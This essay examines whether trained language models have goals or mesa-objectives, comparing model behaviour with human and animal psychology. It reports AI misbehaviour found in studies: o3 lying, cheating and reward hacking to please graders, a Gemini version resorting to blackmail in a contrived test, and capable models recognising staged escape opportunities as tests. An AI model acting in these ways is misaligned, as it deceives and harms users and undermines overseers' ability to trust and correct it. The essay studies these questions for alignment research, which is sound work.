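In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the assumption that a language model wants what a person would want in its place. They used a game in which players set their own goals. In each of 144 rounds, the player picked one of six potions, tried to guess its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients, and then saw whether the guess was right. After the last round, players took a surprise test on all the recipes. The researchers compared 175 people with five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played the game 50 times.

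People spread their choices almost evenly over the six potions. The entropy of their choices, a measure of spread, averaged 1.67, and choosing all six equally often would give 1.79. They typically learned the recipes one by one and then rehearsed them in cycles, although nobody paid them to. Most of the models kept choosing the same potion, often an easy one. GPT-5 and one other model brewed their chosen potions more reliably than people did, but their scores dropped in the surprise test. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people, but runs of every model were less similar to the nearest person than people were to one another. Telling two of the models to act like the student volunteers made little difference.

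The models in these results may still have had goals. A model that keeps brewing a potion it already knows may be trying to succeed in as many rounds as possible, which is a reasonable goal in a game that sets none. But an observer who expected human curiosity would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Models don't share people's needs, so the predictive claim is weaker wherever it depends on assumptions about what people like.

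Observers can partly make up for this by measuring what models do. Separate runs of the same model varied much less than people did, so after watching a few dozen runs, an observer could probably predict the next run better than they could predict the next person. All of this concerns how to guess a goal, not whether internal states about the goal cause the behaviour or where those states are.

### Goals learned from text

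A language model's training text is full of descriptions of people pursuing goals. When a model behaves as if it had a humanlike state, it may just be producing whatever its training text makes likely. Schulz and Scheuber consider this the most important rival explanation. They write about psychiatric states, but the same explanation could apply to goals.

One of Schulz and Scheuber's examples is a 2025 study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, in which GPT-4 filled in an anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose sharply after it read about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush, and fell partway back after it read a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. The study's results could therefore reflect either a state resembling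 anxiety or a skilful continuation of the text. Schulz and Scheuber then reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced similar states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text included a test that ruled out skilful continuation.

An AI that appears to scheme in a test may likewise be continuing a familiar kind of story about AI. The behaviour could still be harmful, and the AI could still have a goal. As Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge, a model that shared the human process would give the same answers as one that merely continued the text. To play a character who pursues a goal through a long and unpredictable task, a model also has to keep working out how to achieve that goal. Internal states about the outcome might then cause its behaviour, even though it learned the role from books.

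People can acquire motives from words too. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps made people afraid of a face in three ways. One group received a shock after seeing the face, another watched someone else receive one, and a third was only told that the face predicted a shock. When the face was clearly visible, all three groups reacted equally, as measured by skin conductance. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, only the first two groups reacted. Fear learned from a description can therefore produce a bodily response, but it doesn't always work the same way as fear learned from experience or observation.

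Researchers can get round the problem by comparing models that receive the same input. The early and late versions of o3 learned from the same documents about what graders and developers want, yet the late version sided with the grader far more often. Those documents cannot explain the difference, which must come from the reinforcement learning in between. However, Schulz and Scheuber suggest that rewards might have strengthened a persona, a character that the model had learned from text, so that the late version came to resemble a character who games tests. To check, researchers could remove the internal feature that corresponds to this character and see whether the behaviour remains.

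The predictive claim still holds fairly well in situations the training text covers, because the text itself helps observers predict what the model will do. The causal claim is less well supported, because goal-like behaviour that would be good evidence of an inner goal in a rat is weaker evidence in a system trained on descriptions of such behaviour.

### One body and many conversations

Someone who decides on Monday to go to a concert on Friday has the same body and most of the same memories on Friday. A language model has the same weights in every conversation but keeps nothing from earlier ones unless somebody supplies the text. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built on language models therefore fail to meet ordinary conditions for being an agent. They distinguish continuity, remaining the same agent during a session, from persistence, being the same agent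 across sessions. Randomness in a model's outputs and its sensitivity to small changes in wording threaten both. Adding a record of earlier conversations helps, but the agent's apparent persistence then depends on whoever selects and summarizes the record.

But a model can have stable tendencies even though its conversations share no memory. In the potion game, the 50 runs of each model shared no memories but still resembled one another more than people did. A tendency in the weights is present at the start of every conversation, much as a person with amnesia can remain shy. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish "in-context" states, which disappear in a fresh conversation, from "lasting" ones, which survive because they are in the weights. A mesa-objective acquired in training would have to be lasting, so a simple first test for one is to check whether the apparent goal persists in a fresh conversation.

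How far a system can pursue a lasting goal without memory depends on the goal. A model could try to please its grader in each of a million separate conversations without remembering any of them. It could not save up for a house that way, because a plan with steps spread over months needs some record of the steps already taken, or a way to work out each time what to do next.

A model can also play a helpful assistant in one conversation and a villain in another. An actor who plays Macbeth does not want to be king of Scotland, and we can find out what the actor wants by talking to them after the show. It isn't clear that we can question a language model out of character in the same way, because every answer it gives comes from some character.

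The predictive claim is therefore weaker across conversations than within one. The causal claim can be true of each conversation separately. The location claim is better supported for an in-context goal than for a person's goal, because the in-context goal is written in the text, as it was for the agent that planned the Valentine's Day party.

### Whether a network can be hungry

Rats that had always avoided a lever linked to salt ran to it as soon as their bodies seemed short of sodium. A need like this rises and falls during the animal's life, and it can change what attracts the animal before it learns anything new. Reward works differently in a neural network. Its main effect is to change the weights during training, and the weights stay fixed once the network is in use.

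When people reported that o3 had lied and cheated while they were using it, many commentators called this "reward hacking", which means getting a high reward in ways the designers did not intend. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes objects that users saw the behaviour after training, when there was no reward to get. He accepts that training might have rewarded lying and cheating, but says nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it had.

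Such behaviour could outlast the reward in at least two ways. It could be a habit, triggered by the kind of task that used to earn reward. Or the model could be pursuing the approval of a grader it believes is present, as someone might go on trying to please a parent who has died. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader would change its behaviour only in the second case. Such a change did alter the behaviour of the late version of o3.

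Engineers could give an agent something closer to hunger. A delivery robot might receive its battery level as an input and assign a higher value to charging stations as the level fell. The formula for how rewarding salt is to a body short of it would work just as well for electricity. An ordinary chatbot has no obvious equivalent of this battery signal.

If a chatbot has no drives, researchers cannot devalue an outcome by sating the chatbot, and have to change its information about the outcome instead. The causal claim does not depend on drives, though. The volunteers who imagined being stranded on an island chose items for a signal fire without being cold or in danger. A lack of drives may even make a network's goals more predictable. The concert-goer might skip the concert because she has a headache, while a network will pursue its goal without getting tired, bored or full, although its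 instructions or a change in context may still distract it. On the location claim, rats have an innate system that adjusts what they want, but this is no reason to expect a similar part in a network, which evolution did not shape.

### Evolution, a lifetime of learning and gradient descent

Byrnes contrasts two ways of producing an agent with goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes the first, a search over networks that may take millions of training episodes and end in a network with no objective. In the second, programmers write an agent that learns, plans and forms goals by design. A separate system monitors the agent as it acts and sends it signals, such as rewards, that steer it towards some goals and away from others. Byrnes calls this a "steered optimizer", and it might need only one long training episode, comparable to a lifetime.

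He thinks the human brain fits both descriptions. Evolution searched over brains, and within each life the innate part of the brain steers the part that learns. Someone who tries a new food and loves it acquires the goal of eating it again and may start going to a different supermarket to get it. People can also resist the steering. A person who refuses to try a drug for fear of addiction is acting on their present goals to avoid acquiring a new one.

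| Process | What it changes | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Genes, and through them innate circuits and ways of learning | Surviving offspring |
| Learning during life | Connections in one brain | Whatever the innate circuits signal as good |
| Gradient descent | The weights of the network | Low loss or high reward |

People acquire goals during their lifetimes through a system that evolution produced. In ordinary training, gradient descent would have to produce both the system and the goals. Reinforcement learning resembles a lifetime of learning in that it strengthens what the agent has just done, but the human case is still poor evidence about how often training produces lasting goals.

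Researchers have begun to study this question directly, by measuring which traits spread during reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give every possible output a score $s$ for some trait, such as agreeing with the user. An update to the model multiplies the probability of each output by some factor $\omega$. As long as the score of each output stays the same, the average level of the trait changes by

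$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

the covariance between the two. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. If an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is $0.5 \times 1.2 - 0.5 = 0.1$, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 60%. The calculation is the same whether or not agreement was what earned the reward.

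In a simulation, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only the quality of an action and varied how common an irrelevant trait was among good and bad actions. The trait spread when it was more common among good actions, declined when it was more common among bad ones, and could not spread if no action had it to begin with. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Following such suggestions is more accurate than guessing among four options, so in this case the trait probably did help the model earn reward, although it was not rewarded directly.

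Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking takes over if training is varied enough. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more variety this requires.

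A calculation simpler than either model illustrates why. Suppose a network trains in $N$ environments. In each, it can earn reward with a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader wants, which works everywhere. The trick starts out 1,000 times as likely. Training in one environment strengthens both strategies there equally, but it also strengthens reward-seeking in all the others. If each of $S$ training steps elsewhere multiplies the odds in favour of reward-seeking by $g$, and the steps are shared equally among environments, the final odds are

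$$\frac{1}{1000}\, g^{\,S(1 - 1/N)}.$$

With $g = 1.1$ and $S = 100$, the odds of reward-seeking over the trick stay at 0.001 for one environment, then rise to 0.12 for two, 1.3 for four and about 5 for ten. The calculation assumes that reward-seeking carries over perfectly between environments. It also ignores the fact that training cannot strengthen a strategy the network never tries.

Reinforcement learning does not seem to produce reward-seeking in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a single course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result.

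The strong conclusion, that trained networks do have mesa-objectives, therefore needs evidence about training. Even that evidence mostly concerns traits, and a trait that spreads may be a habit rather than a goal. The weak conclusion is unaffected because it doesn't depend on how people acquired their goals.

### When a network resembles a brain

Neuroscientists sometimes train a network on a task and then compare its activity with a brain's. In a 2014 study, Yamins and colleagues trained a network to recognize objects in pictures. The activity of its top layer predicted 48.5% of the variation in the responses of individual neurons in an area of the monkey brain that supports object recognition, about twice as much as the other models they tested. Results like these might lead people to hope that trained networks and brains also pursue goals in similar ways.

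Elber-Dorozko, in *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, argues that a network built for one task is likely to explain how the brain performs that task only if the brain has a sub-system dedicated to it. A sub-system is a set of properties and states that serve only that task, and it need not be in one place. A scientist who has never seen a light bulb might notice that it gives off heat and build a radiator to explain how. The radiator heats well, and both devices warm up when connected to electricity, but she has missed that the bulb is built to give light and heats only as a side effect. Similarly, brains did not evolve to play chess, so a program built only for chess will probably play differently from a person. *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, another version of Elber-Dorozko's paper, adds that researchers often overstate how similar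 the origins of brains and networks are.

The human brain may well have a dedicated sub-system for seeking salt when the body lacks it. Getting to a concert looks more like playing chess, since it draws on memory, planning and a liking for music, all of which also serve other purposes. A network trained only to reach concert halls could therefore have much more specialized machinery for doing so than a person has. The channels that track cheese in the maze network may be specialized because the network had nothing else to learn.

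The differences between brains and networks most weaken claims about where networks store goals. Finding a separate goal store in people would be weak evidence that networks have one, and failing to find one in people is equally weak evidence that networks lack one. Similar activity in brains and networks would not settle the question, since very different computations can produce correlated signals. But people who have goals without a separate goal store would still be a counterexample to the claim that having goals requires one, whether or not networks resemble brains.

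### Copying, rerunning and editing

Researchers have to infer what a person wants mostly from behaviour, because they can't copy the person and can seldom intervene in the brain. But they can copy a neural network exactly, put one copy through some experience and keep the other as it was. Schulz and Scheuber compare this to being able to examine a patient again as she was before she fell ill.

Intervening on internal parts can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber give the example of learned helplessness, in which animals that receive shocks they can't stop often fail to escape later shocks that they could. For decades, psychologists thought the animals had learned that nothing they did would help. But long exposure to shocks might make animals passive by default, and they might suppress this response when they learn that they have control.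 Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats stopped shocks by turning a wheel. A day later, in a new task, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, which favoured the second explanation.

Researchers can also retrain a network with part of its training changed to find out where a behaviour came from, whereas they cannot raise the same child again with a different parent. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, investigated why a version of Gemini confused dates and, in a highly contrived test, resorted to blackmail. Its developers had trained it on answers written by another model, the teacher. For some small sets of questions, replacing the teacher's answers with those of a different model removed both behaviours, while deleting the questions altogether did not. The behaviours had evidently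 come largely from the teacher.

Repeating a network's training can show how much the result depends on chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) started 60 training runs from the same small model, with the same questions in the same order, and let the model score its own answers. Each run used one of two wordings to ask for a score. The resulting models had very different characters, including one that claimed humanlike feelings, a party loyalist and one that produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls it a toy project, and letting a model set its own reward is unusual. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a network's goals can be predicted from its training material alone, as goal reductionists hope.

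Being able to examine and edit a network does not guarantee that researchers will understand it. Editing the cheese channels redirected the mouse but did not show whether the channels held a goal or a belief. Most outsiders can't even examine the weights of the leading companies' models. But a developer can examine its own model, so it has less excuse than a biographer for relying on behaviour when it attributes a goal. Better access makes the causal claim and the location claim much easier to test, but no more likely to be true of a network.

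### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

The concert-goer's friends are good at predicting what she will do when a bus breaks down because they have seen her, and many other people, handle similar problems. Worries about mesa-objectives are about situations unlike anything in training, such as an AI having a real opportunity to escape its developers' control. Attributing goals to people has thus worked well on an easier prediction task.

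*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training leaves a model's motivations even less determined than its actions. Similarly, a shop assistant who has never been alone with the till might have a spotless record because she is honest or because she is afraid of being caught. The post adds that if the same actions can go with different motives, developers might be able to preserve good motives even in training that happens to reward greedy behaviour.

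People pose this problem too, as the shop assistant shows, and predictions about them sometimes fail in unfamiliar conditions. For example, few relatives of a careful saver would predict that a drug for Parkinson's disease could turn him into a gambler. But employers can draw on experience with many other people who have been left alone with a till. There may be no comparable cases for a new kind of AI in a new kind of situation.

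Developers can create unfamiliar situations on purpose, as the researchers did when they moved the cheese out of the corner where the mouse had always found it. This works well in a maze but less well for a capable language model, which may recognize a staged opportunity to escape as a test.

The predictive claim is therefore weakest in the situations that matter most to alignment writers. The causal claim can help somewhat there. Someone who had only watched o3 keep its promises might have expected it to continue. If they also knew that its honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, they could expect trouble wherever it came to believe that the grader cared only about finishing the task, even if they had never seen such a case.
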